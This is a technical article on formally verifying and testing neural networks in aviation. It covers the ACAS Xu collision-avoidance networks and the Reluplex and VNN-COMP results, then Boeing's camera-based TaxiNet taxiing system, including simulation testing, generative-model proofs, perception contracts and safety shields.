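ACAS Xu advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its networks take a few measured quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and a reference table holds the intended advice for 120 million combinations of them. This is much closer to a full list of correct outputs than engineers have for a car at a stopped school bus, where Texas law defines how the car must behave but nobody can list the correct output for every possible camera frame. Researchers have also written ten requirements for the ACAS Xu networks as exact inequalities. Formal verification should therefore work for these networks if it works for any learned component in a vehicle.

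ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large commercial aircraft.

### Computing the table

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) uses seven variables to describe an encounter between a drone and another aircraft, the intruder.

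| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder, in feet |
| θ | Direction to the intruder, measured from the drone's heading |
| ψ | Intruder's heading, measured from the drone's heading |
| v_own | Drone's speed, in feet per second |
| v_int | Intruder's speed, in feet per second |
| τ | Seconds until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

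The system then chooses one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the drone can keep its course. The other four are weak left and weak right, which are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right, which are turns of 3 degrees per second.

Engineers computed the best advisory without any training data. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities, and set penalties for collisions and for disruptive alerts. A method called dynamic programming then gives each advisory *a* in each state *s* a score:

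score(*s*, *a*) = immediate reward + Σ (probability of next state *s′*) × (best score in *s′*)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the penalty is 1 point for an alert and 100,000 for a collision. An alert to turn that leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision scores −1 − 10 = −11. Keeping course with no alert and a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision scores −100, so the turn is better.

The full computation produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The engineers removed grid points in regions where the scores vary smoothly, which left 120 million points with five scores each, or a little over two gigabytes. For an encounter that falls between grid points, the system uses the scores at the nearest one.

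A tester can turn any grid point into a complete test vector by looking up the advisory with the best score. But the table's advice depends on the model used to compute it. If the engineers underestimated how suddenly intruders turn, or set the penalty for alerts too high, the table contains wrong advice, and a network that copies it perfectly will give the same wrong advice.

### Replacing the table with 45 networks

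Two gigabytes was too much memory for the certified computers on existing aircraft, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit. Storing just the best advisory for each grid point, at three bits each, would take about 45 megabytes. But the system needs all five scores because its sensors are imperfect. It considers several possible positions for the intruder, weights the scores at each position by its likelihood, and picks the advisory with the best weighted total.

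The best alternative to a neural network was a decision tree. Trees of up to 100 megabytes still gave an advisory that differed from the table's in more than 6 per cent of states, and they were far too large to read.

A 2.4-megabyte network did better after the researchers changed how they trained it. Ordinary training, which minimises the squared error in the scores, produced networks that matched the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often nearly equal and a small error can reverse their order. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily if those errors made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. Agreement on turning advisories rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

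In millions of simulated encounters, the network outperformed the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and was slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attribute the network's advantage to its scores changing gradually, whereas the table's advice jumps from one grid point to the next. The table is therefore an imperfect oracle, since the network is not always wrong when the two disagree.

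To speed up the calculation, engineers later replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and outputs five scores. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights, and all 45 together take up less than three megabytes. People can interpret the inputs and outputs but not the weights, so any requirement has to be about the inputs and outputs.

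### Requirements as inequalities

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) published ten such requirements, which they call properties, for an early prototype of the 45 networks. The best advisory has the lowest score in these networks but the highest in the table.

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. It applies to every input with

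1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

where the angles are in radians, so that 0.06 is about 3.4 degrees and 3.10 is nearly a half turn. For all these inputs the network must not advise "clear of conflict" (COC):

score(COC) > min[score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right)]

Property 7 covers one network, for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and τ = 100, meaning that the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds. With so much time left, the network should never advise a strong turn, whatever the intruder's position, heading and speed:

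min[score(COC), score(weak left), score(weak right)] < min[score(strong left), score(strong right)]

Property 8 also has τ = 100, but the previous advisory was "weak left". The intruder is behind the drone, to its right, and flying in nearly the same direction:

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200

Here the network should either continue with "weak left" or switch to "clear of conflict", so one of those two must have the lowest score.

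Each property covers infinitely many inputs, so only a proof can establish it. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate would be about one in 500,000 encounters.

### How a proof works

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the method. A ReLU, the simple non-linear step in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The toy network is

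*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), for *x* between −1 and 1

and the property to prove is *y* < 1.5. Testing *x* = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives outputs of 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which all pass, but leaves every other value of *x* unchecked.

Bound propagation pushes the whole range through the network at once. The simplest version uses plain intervals:

1. *x* lies between −1 and 1, and so does −*x*.
2. ReLU(*x*) therefore lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−*x*).
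3. Their sum *y* lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The sum could reach 2 only if both neurons output 1, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same *x*.

Plain intervals can prove the property only if the range is split at *x* = 0. For *x* between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always 0, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. For *x* between −1 and 0, the first neuron is always 0, and *y* again lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

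Each split fixes some neurons as on or off, and once all of them are fixed, the network is a linear formula. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, so practical tools have to avoid most of the splits. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network.

One way is to use tighter bounds. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (1 + *x*)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels the *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1 without a split. The strongest current tools use linear bounds of this kind and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

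### Reluplex and the property it found violated

Before 2017, dedicated verification tools could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, handled the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks by postponing case splits while it searched for a counterexample.

Reluplex treats each neuron as two numbers, the weighted sum that goes in and the value that comes out, and at first allows the pair to break the ReLU rule. Without that rule, the network is a set of linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve. Reluplex then repairs the neurons one by one. If it has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The search can end with an assignment that obeys every rule, which is a counterexample, or with a contradiction in every branch, which proves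 the property. After splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, Reluplex could often work out the state of all the others from the bounds.

Reluplex's most useful result was an input for which the network violates property 8, found after 11 hours and almost 117,000 splits. The network's advice for that input also disagreed with the table. Earlier simulations had shown signs of a discrepancy there, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

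Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when a much slower intruder is far away. Reluplex reported violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The mistake was in the specification, which did not account for the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Because of this bias, they may rank "clear of conflict" last after a turn, even when the intruder is distant.

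### The same networks in 2026

These networks are now a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. In this version of the benchmark, properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, and the other six apply to one network each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved every problem, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

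The table below compares Reluplex with PyRAT on the networks that Reluplex checked. Ladner and colleagues number the problems without naming their properties, so matching PyRAT's results to properties requires assuming that the list is ordered by property and network. The totals fit this assumption.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a distant, slow intruder keeps the COC score below a threshold | 41 networks proved, 4 timed out; 110 hours in all | 45 proved, in under 3 seconds each |
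| 2: a distant, slow intruder never makes COC the worst advisory | 1 proved, 35 violated; 23 hours in all | 2 proved, 34 violated, in under 26 seconds each |
| 6: a distant intruder leads to COC | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 10 seconds |
| 7: no strong turn with large vertical separation | Timed out | Violated; found in 2 seconds |
| 8: continue weak left or switch to COC | Violated; found in 11 hours | Violated; found in 1.4 seconds |

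The speedup comes partly from hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but a drop from days to seconds also reflects much better algorithms. PyRAT also settled property 7, which Reluplex could not, by showing that the network sometimes advises a strong turn 100 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

The two columns differ for one network on property 2. Reluplex reported a violation, but if this reading of the list is correct, several tools in 2026 independently proved that none exists. Neither publication explains the difference. Possible causes include a rounding error in Reluplex and a small change in the benchmark files.

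Small networks with few inputs are among the easier problems in the competition. With only five inputs, a tool can divide the input range into pieces, as in the toy example, but an image has too many pixels for that, so the tool must split on neurons. Still, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million weights, far larger than the networks that the National Academies described as the limit in 2023. Those problems concern small changes to pixel values. On 45 traffic-sign problems of the same sort, α,β-CROWN found 36 violations and no tool proved any property. Proofs about more meaningful changes to a camera's view, such as a change in an aircraft's position on a runway, need another way of describing the inputs.

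### Real numbers and rounded numbers

A typical proof treats a network as a formula over real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round after each operation. In standard double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001 depending on which pair the computer adds first. An error that small can change which advisory has the lowest score, but only when two scores are almost equal. A network that was proved to satisfy a property might therefore violate it when running on the aircraft.

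Rounding also affects the verifier. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so it used floating-point numbers. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivot steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks raise confidence in the results but don't guarantee them.

VNN-COMP deducts points for wrong answers, so its organisers needed a rule for this problem. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample that met the constraints within a small tolerance, which meant that two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the toy network satisfies the property *y* < 1.00005 because *y* never exceeds 1 for permitted inputs. Under a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could submit *x* = 1.00005, which lies just outside the permitted range and gives *y* = 1.00005. The judges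 would have to accept this as a violation, and also accept another tool's valid proof that no violation exists.

In 2026 the organisers required the submitted input to lie exactly within the permitted range. They ran it through the network again with a fixed version of the software and checked the output. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was accepted, and any tool that claimed a proof was wrong. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still got full points, but the organisers did not use the result against a tool that claimed a proof. In the toy case, *x* = 1.00005 would now fail, while *x* = 1, which gives *y* = 1, would earn full points without counting against a claimed proof.

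This suits a contest because it makes verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues concede that a borderline counterexample may still be valid in one implementation and invalid in another. An aircraft manufacturer needs a more reliable verdict. It could ask for a proof with a margin, for example that the best advisory beats the others by more than the largest possible rounding error, or for a proof about the specific arithmetic the onboard computer uses. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

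Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the main part of the competition, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong answers or for reporting violations without a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, was penalised for one answer. Vibecheck, which came second, received no such penalty, although its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they must currently trust the tool when it reports that none exists. In the long term, the organisers aim to make tools output proofs that a separate program can check.

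### Properties that miss the point

Reluplex proved property 3, which requires a turn in a head-on encounter, for all 42 networks to which it applies, but this is a much weaker guarantee of safety than it sounds. The property covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn changes the drone's heading by less than three degrees and moves it about 22 feet sideways. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so if the aircraft are at the same height, the turn comes far too late to prevent one.

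The property is still worth proving, because a network that output "clear of conflict" at that moment would be seriously faulty. But it only rules out absurd behaviour, as do most of the ten properties. A network could satisfy all ten and still give poor advice in the many encounters they don't cover.

A much stronger specification would require the network to give the same advisory as the table everywhere. Because the table uses the nearest grid point, its advisory is constant within a small cell around each point, so a verifier could check the network cell by cell. At one second per cell, checking 120 million cells would take one machine almost four years, or 100 machines about two weeks.

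Some cells would fail, and the engineers could keep the table as a fallback for those. The aircraft would carry the networks, a list of the failed cells and their original scores. If the drone entered a failed cell, the system would look up the scores instead of running the network. The 120 megabytes available can hold about 5 per cent of the table's scores at full precision, and perhaps twice that at half precision.

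It is unclear whether the failures would fit. The network that Julian and colleagues trained disagreed with the table in 6 to 10 per cent of the states where the table advises a turn, but it advises a turn in only some states. Many failures would lie along the boundaries between advisories, where a smooth function cannot follow the table's steps exactly. Smoothness may also have made the network better than the table there. A fallback would therefore lose some of the network's advantage, but its advice would be something engineers can look up. It would have to compare scores as well as advisories, because the system averages scores over several possible positions of the intruder.

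### From single advisories to whole encounters

Even perfect agreement with the table at every single moment would not show how the closed loop behaves. In flight, each advisory also affects which of the 45 networks runs next, because it becomes the previous advisory. The pilot or autopilot may respond late, and the intruder may turn. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions, and suggested combining their method with earlier work that looked for collision-free regions in an ACAS X table.

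Closed-loop proofs like these require a model of how both aircraft move, as well as a network that stays fixed. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, point out that a network that keeps learning in operation needs checks while it runs, because a proof about its old weights no longer applies.

Researchers used automated search to test the wider ACAS X family over whole encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes these tests on prototypes that the FAA supplied during development. A reinforcement-learning program controls the chance events in a simulator, such as sensor noise and pilot behaviour, and learns which sequences end in a near mid-air collision. It controls these events by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, so it needs no access to the collision-avoidance system's internals.

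The program looks for the most likely collision. Finding just any collision would be too easy, because a simulated pilot who ignores every instruction will eventually hit something. An encounter that ends safely scores negative infinity. One that ends in a collision scores the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of all the chance events along the way, so a more probable path scores higher. For example, a collision that needs three independent events, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a probability of one in 1,000. A collision that needs only a single one-in-100 event is ten times more likely, so it scores higher.

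The researchers ran the search on two-aircraft and three-aircraft encounters. They also ran a differential version that compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, because this can reveal encounters that TCAS handles and ACAS X does not. They reported the results to the ACAS X developers, who could use them while the design was still changing.

The search covers what the proofs leave out, including sensors, pilots and the sequence of advisories, but it gives no guarantee, and what counts as "likely" depends on the probabilities in the simulator. These tests were also run on the FAA's prototypes, not the 45 networks. Because the method treats the system as a black box, engineers could repeat it with the networks in place of the table. They could start some of the searches from the counterexamples to properties 7 and 8 to see whether either can lead to a near collision.

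## TaxiNet: a camera network that steers an aircraft on the runway

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed for the US defence research agency DARPA to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers, so a verifier can cover their whole input range, but TaxiNet takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A neural network estimates two numbers from each image. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between its nose and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

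An output such as "2 metres right of the line, pointing 3 degrees right" is easy to read, and in a simulator testers can compare it with the aircraft's true position. TaxiNet is a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy, but researchers have used it to try many of the current methods for checking a camera network inside a control loop.

### A requirement with a score

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, wrote it in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time:

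□ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

CTE is the cross-track error in metres, and the box means "at every moment of the run".

A pass-or-fail verdict treats a run that drifts 1.4 metres off the line the same as one that never leaves it. The researchers therefore also gave each run a robustness value, ρ, which for this requirement is

ρ = 1.5 − (largest |CTE| during the run)

If the largest deviation is 2.1 metres, ρ is −0.6. A negative value means the aircraft violated the requirement, and a small positive value means it nearly did. An automated search can use these values to look for failures near the runs that almost failed.

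Many of the tests started with the aircraft up to 8 metres off the line, which would violate the requirement immediately. For these the researchers used a weaker version:

◇[0,10] □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

The diamond means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds", so the aircraft has to get within 1.5 metres by the tenth second and then stay there. The robustness value is 1.5 minus the largest deviation from the tenth second onward. An aircraft that starts 6 metres off but has a largest deviation of 0.4 metres in that later period scores 1.1. Under the original requirement, it would score −4.5.

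### Searching over runway conditions

The researchers used VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, and Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes by ranges and probabilities. Their Scenic program varied six parameters: the aircraft's distance from the centreline (up to 8 metres), its distance along the runway (up to 2,000 metres), its heading (up to 30 degrees off course), the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the type of cloud and the amount of rain. Two-thirds of the runs had no rain.

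Each test vector consists of six values and the weaker requirement. For each vector, the X-Plane flight simulator ran for 30 seconds, rendering the camera images and moving the aircraft according to TaxiNet's steering. The researchers chose the ranges for the six values so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time.

Boeing gave a test team at the University of California, Berkeley, a trained network without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they did not know in advance where its gaps might be. After drawing their first conclusions, the team learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the tests. The results of the two rounds agreed qualitatively, and the published figures come from the second.

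TaxiNet met the weaker requirement in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, and in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway. With this many runs, the first figure is accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points for this mix of conditions. These results don't give a failure rate for real taxiing, because real aircraft rarely start 8 metres off the line at a 30-degree angle. Failures were common enough that random sampling was sufficient to find them.

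### From failed runs to causes

VerifAI stores the six parameter values and the robustness value of every run in a table. Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each parameter and found several patterns.

Performance was similar along the runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered off completely and ρ fell to about −30. The airport map shows that another runway crosses the test runway at about 1,450 metres. In the simulator's images of the crossing, the test runway's centreline and edge markings are obscured.

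TaxiNet's performance also varied with the time of day. It did well in the late morning but consistently badly in the early morning, which the researchers attributed to dim light. It also did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, when the runway is bright and easy to see. Brightness could not be the problem, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. Dark clouds made its performance much worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm.

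The researchers compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was affecting performance, they fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. Performance still fluctuated strongly through the afternoon, but the fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in X-Plane.

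The shadow explanation is therefore faithful. The explanation for the early-morning failures has less support, because the researchers report no similar experiment in which they changed only the light level.

The shadow was not one of the six parameters, and the search could reveal it only because it depends on time of day and cloud, which were both parameters. A cause unrelated to any of the six would have appeared as unexplained scatter or not at all. Choosing the parameters is therefore a large part of the work, and the initial guesses can be wrong. The researchers first included a tyre mark on the runway, then dropped it because it made almost no difference.

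To find out which component was at fault, they reran the failing cases with the true cross-track and heading errors in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the weaker requirement every time. The controller was therefore adequate for those cases, and the network's estimates had caused all the failures. The rerun was easy because only two numbers pass between the components, and the simulator supplies the true value of both.

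### What retraining repaired

The researchers then trained new versions of the network, keeping the amount of training data the same.

| Training images | Runs that met the weaker requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread samples from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra samples near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

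The first retraining removed the network's dependence on time of day and cloud. Neither of the two general image sets fixed its errors at the crossing. The version retrained with extra images from the crossing rarely steered the aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line there. This version also did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway.

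Adding failure cases to an already retrained network was even less successful. The researchers trained the 82 per cent version further with 20 per cent more images. The score rose to 85 per cent when the extra images were ordinary ones, but fell to 73 per cent when they all showed the area around the crossing. Training on examples of a known failure can evidently make the whole system worse.

The improvement from 55 to 86 per cent probably also makes the network look somewhat better than it is, because the new training images came from essentially the same Scenic program as the test runs, on the same runway and in the same simulator. The tests therefore show that the network learned those conditions, but they are little evidence of how it would perform at a different airport. Even under those conditions, 14 per cent of runs failed, which the researchers call "clearly not good enough" for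 a safety-critical system.

### Proofs with a generated camera image

Proving that TaxiNet is safe requires describing every image the camera might produce from each position. The proof would fail if it allowed every possible combination of pixels, because there will always be some meaningless image that makes the network steer off the runway.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images resembling a training set. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's cross-track error, its heading error, and two numbers that account for differences between images from the same position. Connecting the generator's output to the perception network's input makes a single network with only four inputs, which verifiers can analyze with the interval bounds and case splits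 they use on ACAS Xu.

The researchers divided the possible starting states, up to 10 metres and 10 degrees either side of the centreline, into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angles that any generated image could lead to. The equations of motion then give the range of positions the aircraft could reach next, and the calculation repeats from there. If the range never touches the runway's edge, every start in that cell is safe. The bounds get looser at each step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces this loosening by joining several time steps into one large network and bounding them together.

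The method needed major simplifications. The researchers reduced the original colour images of 200 × 360 pixels (216,000 numbers) to grey images of 8 × 16 pixels (128 numbers). The perception network, TinyTaxiNet, is a small one for images of that size. They also replaced the first generator with a simpler network that imitates it. The requirement was to stay on the runway, which is much weaker than staying within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

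More importantly, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training images contained no afternoon shadows, it will probably not draw any, and the proof would then not cover the failure that VerifAI found. The 2021 researchers measured how much of the range of plausible images their generator covers, but they measured this on sample images and did not prove it.

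### World models with physical settings

The GAN's two extra inputs have no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of them does not correspond to any known range of weather or light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces them with physical quantities such as lighting in its world model, a network that generates what the camera would see from a given position. A proof over a range of these inputs therefore applies to a stated set of conditions, which is much closer to an operational design domain.

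For taxiing, the researchers report only how closely the generated images match images not used in training. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical, their model scored 0.904, and the 2021 generator of the same size scored 0.849. They ran the proofs on a different problem, braking a car before it reaches a stationary obstacle. They divided the range of starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells.

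| Camera model | Method | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

On grey images, the newer method proved 3,867 more cells safe than the earlier one. The verifier proved 2,208 of these by calculating forwards, step by step, where the car could go. For other cells, it also worked backwards, calculating which states could lead to a crash and then showing that the car cannot reach them. This proved 1,105 of the additional cells safe, as well as all 2,669 that the earlier method had proved. The full grey-image proof took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed.

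Over a third of the cells are unsafe, but most of these failures are unavoidable. At the benchmark's maximum braking of about 7.9 m/s², the car can't stop in time from nearly a third of the starting states, even if it brakes fully at once.

The colour proofs also required a simpler perception network than the one in the original benchmark. In ten processor-hours, the verifier could prove 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original type, although the original type's distance estimates had less than half the error. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to prove safe, and a proof about a less accurate network doesn't necessarily improve safety.

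Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the generated camera images. They trained and tested their models on simulated images, and no proof connects those models to a real camera.

### Proofs that leave the images out

Another option is to leave out the camera and the network and work out which wrong estimates the rest of the system can tolerate. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) pessimistically assumed that the network might output anything. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states, with cross-track error and heading error each divided into three bands. A program then worked backwards from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft is more than 8 metres off the line or has turned more than 35 degrees.

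The program produces requirements that a person can read. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the centreline and pointing more than 11.66 degrees to the right. One generated requirement lists three acceptable outputs:

- near the centreline, pointing right
- right of the centreline, pointing straight ahead
- right of the centreline, pointing right

Only the last is correct, but the other two are harmless errors because all three make the controller turn left. Engineers get a checkable specification for a camera network without describing any pixels. Boeing was using these specifications to help work out its requirements for such networks.

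The same analysis can produce a monitor that checks the network's estimates during operation. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it uses only the sequence of estimates, and it stops the system when a sequence could lead to an unsafe state. It's small, with seven states for the three-band model and 301 when the researchers used 101 bands. In the model, the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway, however bad the network is.

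This guarantee is strong, but it depends on the monitor stopping the aircraft. Using error rates from 11,108 Boeing images, the researchers calculated that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The guarantee also assumes that the simplified model of the aircraft's movement is right and that stopping is safe.

A perception contract is less pessimistic because it assumes that the network's errors stay within limits. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one. Engineers collect the network's estimates and the true positions, find the error limit that best fits the data, and prove that the vehicle is safe whenever the errors stay within it. The limit can vary with position. If the proof fails, they can remove some operating conditions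 and try again. Researchers have used this procedure to find ranges of light and sun angle that are safe for automated landing.

The proof about the vehicle can be complete, but the contract rests on the collected data. A verifier cannot prove that the network satisfies the contract, because the network's inputs do not include the true position. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that fixed error limits are too rigid for varied conditions, and that engineers should validate the perception model as part of the same method.

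### Error probabilities for each kind of light

Engineers can also replace the limits with measured probabilities. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided TaxiNet's possible states into 15 combinations of position and heading, and counted how often the network confused one with another. They kept separate counts for bright and dark images because the network put the heading in the right band in 91 per cent of bright images but 54 per cent of dark ones.

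These counts give the probability that the aircraft moves from state *s* to state *s′* in one step:

P(*s* → *s′*) = Σ (probability that the network outputs *y* in state *s*) × [1 if the controller's response to *y* leads to *s′*, otherwise 0]

Repeating the calculation gives the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres off the line or turned more than 35 degrees. The table below covers two 20-step periods for an aircraft that has at least a 90 per cent probability of starting close to the line and nearly straight.

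| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

If engineers did not separate the images, they would get the pooled figure, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

The researchers also derived a bound that applies when nobody knows how the light will change. If the probability of failure in any one period is at most ε, and the aircraft's state stays within suitable limits from one period to the next, then the probability of failure over *k* periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark, they proved that these conditions hold with ε = 0.306. The bound after five periods is then 84 per cent, which is valid but too high to be of much use. In bright light alone they could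 use ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 10 per cent after ten periods.

All these figures come from a model that draws a new error at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the lighting and the aircraft's current state. Real errors tend to persist. At the runway crossing, the markings are missing from several frames in a row, and the network is likely to make a similar mistake in each. Repeated errors keep steering the aircraft the same way instead of partly cancelling out, as independent errors would. The calculated probabilities could therefore be much too low for such places. Watson and colleagues advise readers to treat the numbers with caution because the model is so simplified.

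### Shields that allow for uncertainty

A shield is a program that blocks dangerous actions while the system is running. Ordinary shields need to know the vehicle's true state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, adapted one to a network that makes mistakes, by having the network output a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. They used conformal prediction, which works as follows:

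1. Take labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Record the probability that the network gave to the true state in each image.
3. Choose a threshold that, for example, 95 per cent of these probabilities exceed.
4. In operation, output every state whose probability exceeds the threshold.

If new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the set contains the true state at least 95 per cent of the time. For small samples, the threshold needs a slight correction. The shield then permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the set contains "centred" and "slightly right", turning left may be the only permitted action. If it includes both edges of the taxiway, there may be no permitted action, which leaves the vehicle stuck.

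The researchers tested the shield with 5,500 images from a simulated wheeled robot on a taxiway, then calculated what would happen over up to 30 steps. The robot was generally less likely to leave the taxiway with this shield than with one that relies on a single estimate. It could also complete more runs with 95 per cent sets, but with 99 or 99.5 per cent sets it was very likely to get stuck because the sets were so large.

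Scarbro and colleagues prove less than their abstract suggests. They prove an upper limit on the probability of failure over a whole run, but only for a robot with perfect perception that never gets stuck. If the shield accepts a 10 per cent risk at each step, that limit is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent, after 30 steps. For imperfect perception, they leave even the safety of a single action to future work. This case is difficult because the shield changes where the robot goes, so the images it sees no longer come from the distribution used to set the threshold.

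### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

The VerifAI study of TaxiNet took place entirely in a flight simulator, and a rendered shadow may affect the network differently from a real one. The best direct evidence on whether simulator findings carry over to the real world comes from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), in which Fremont, Kim and colleagues used VerifAI and Scenic to choose tests for a real self-driving car on a closed track in California. They first built a detailed copy of the track in a driving simulator.

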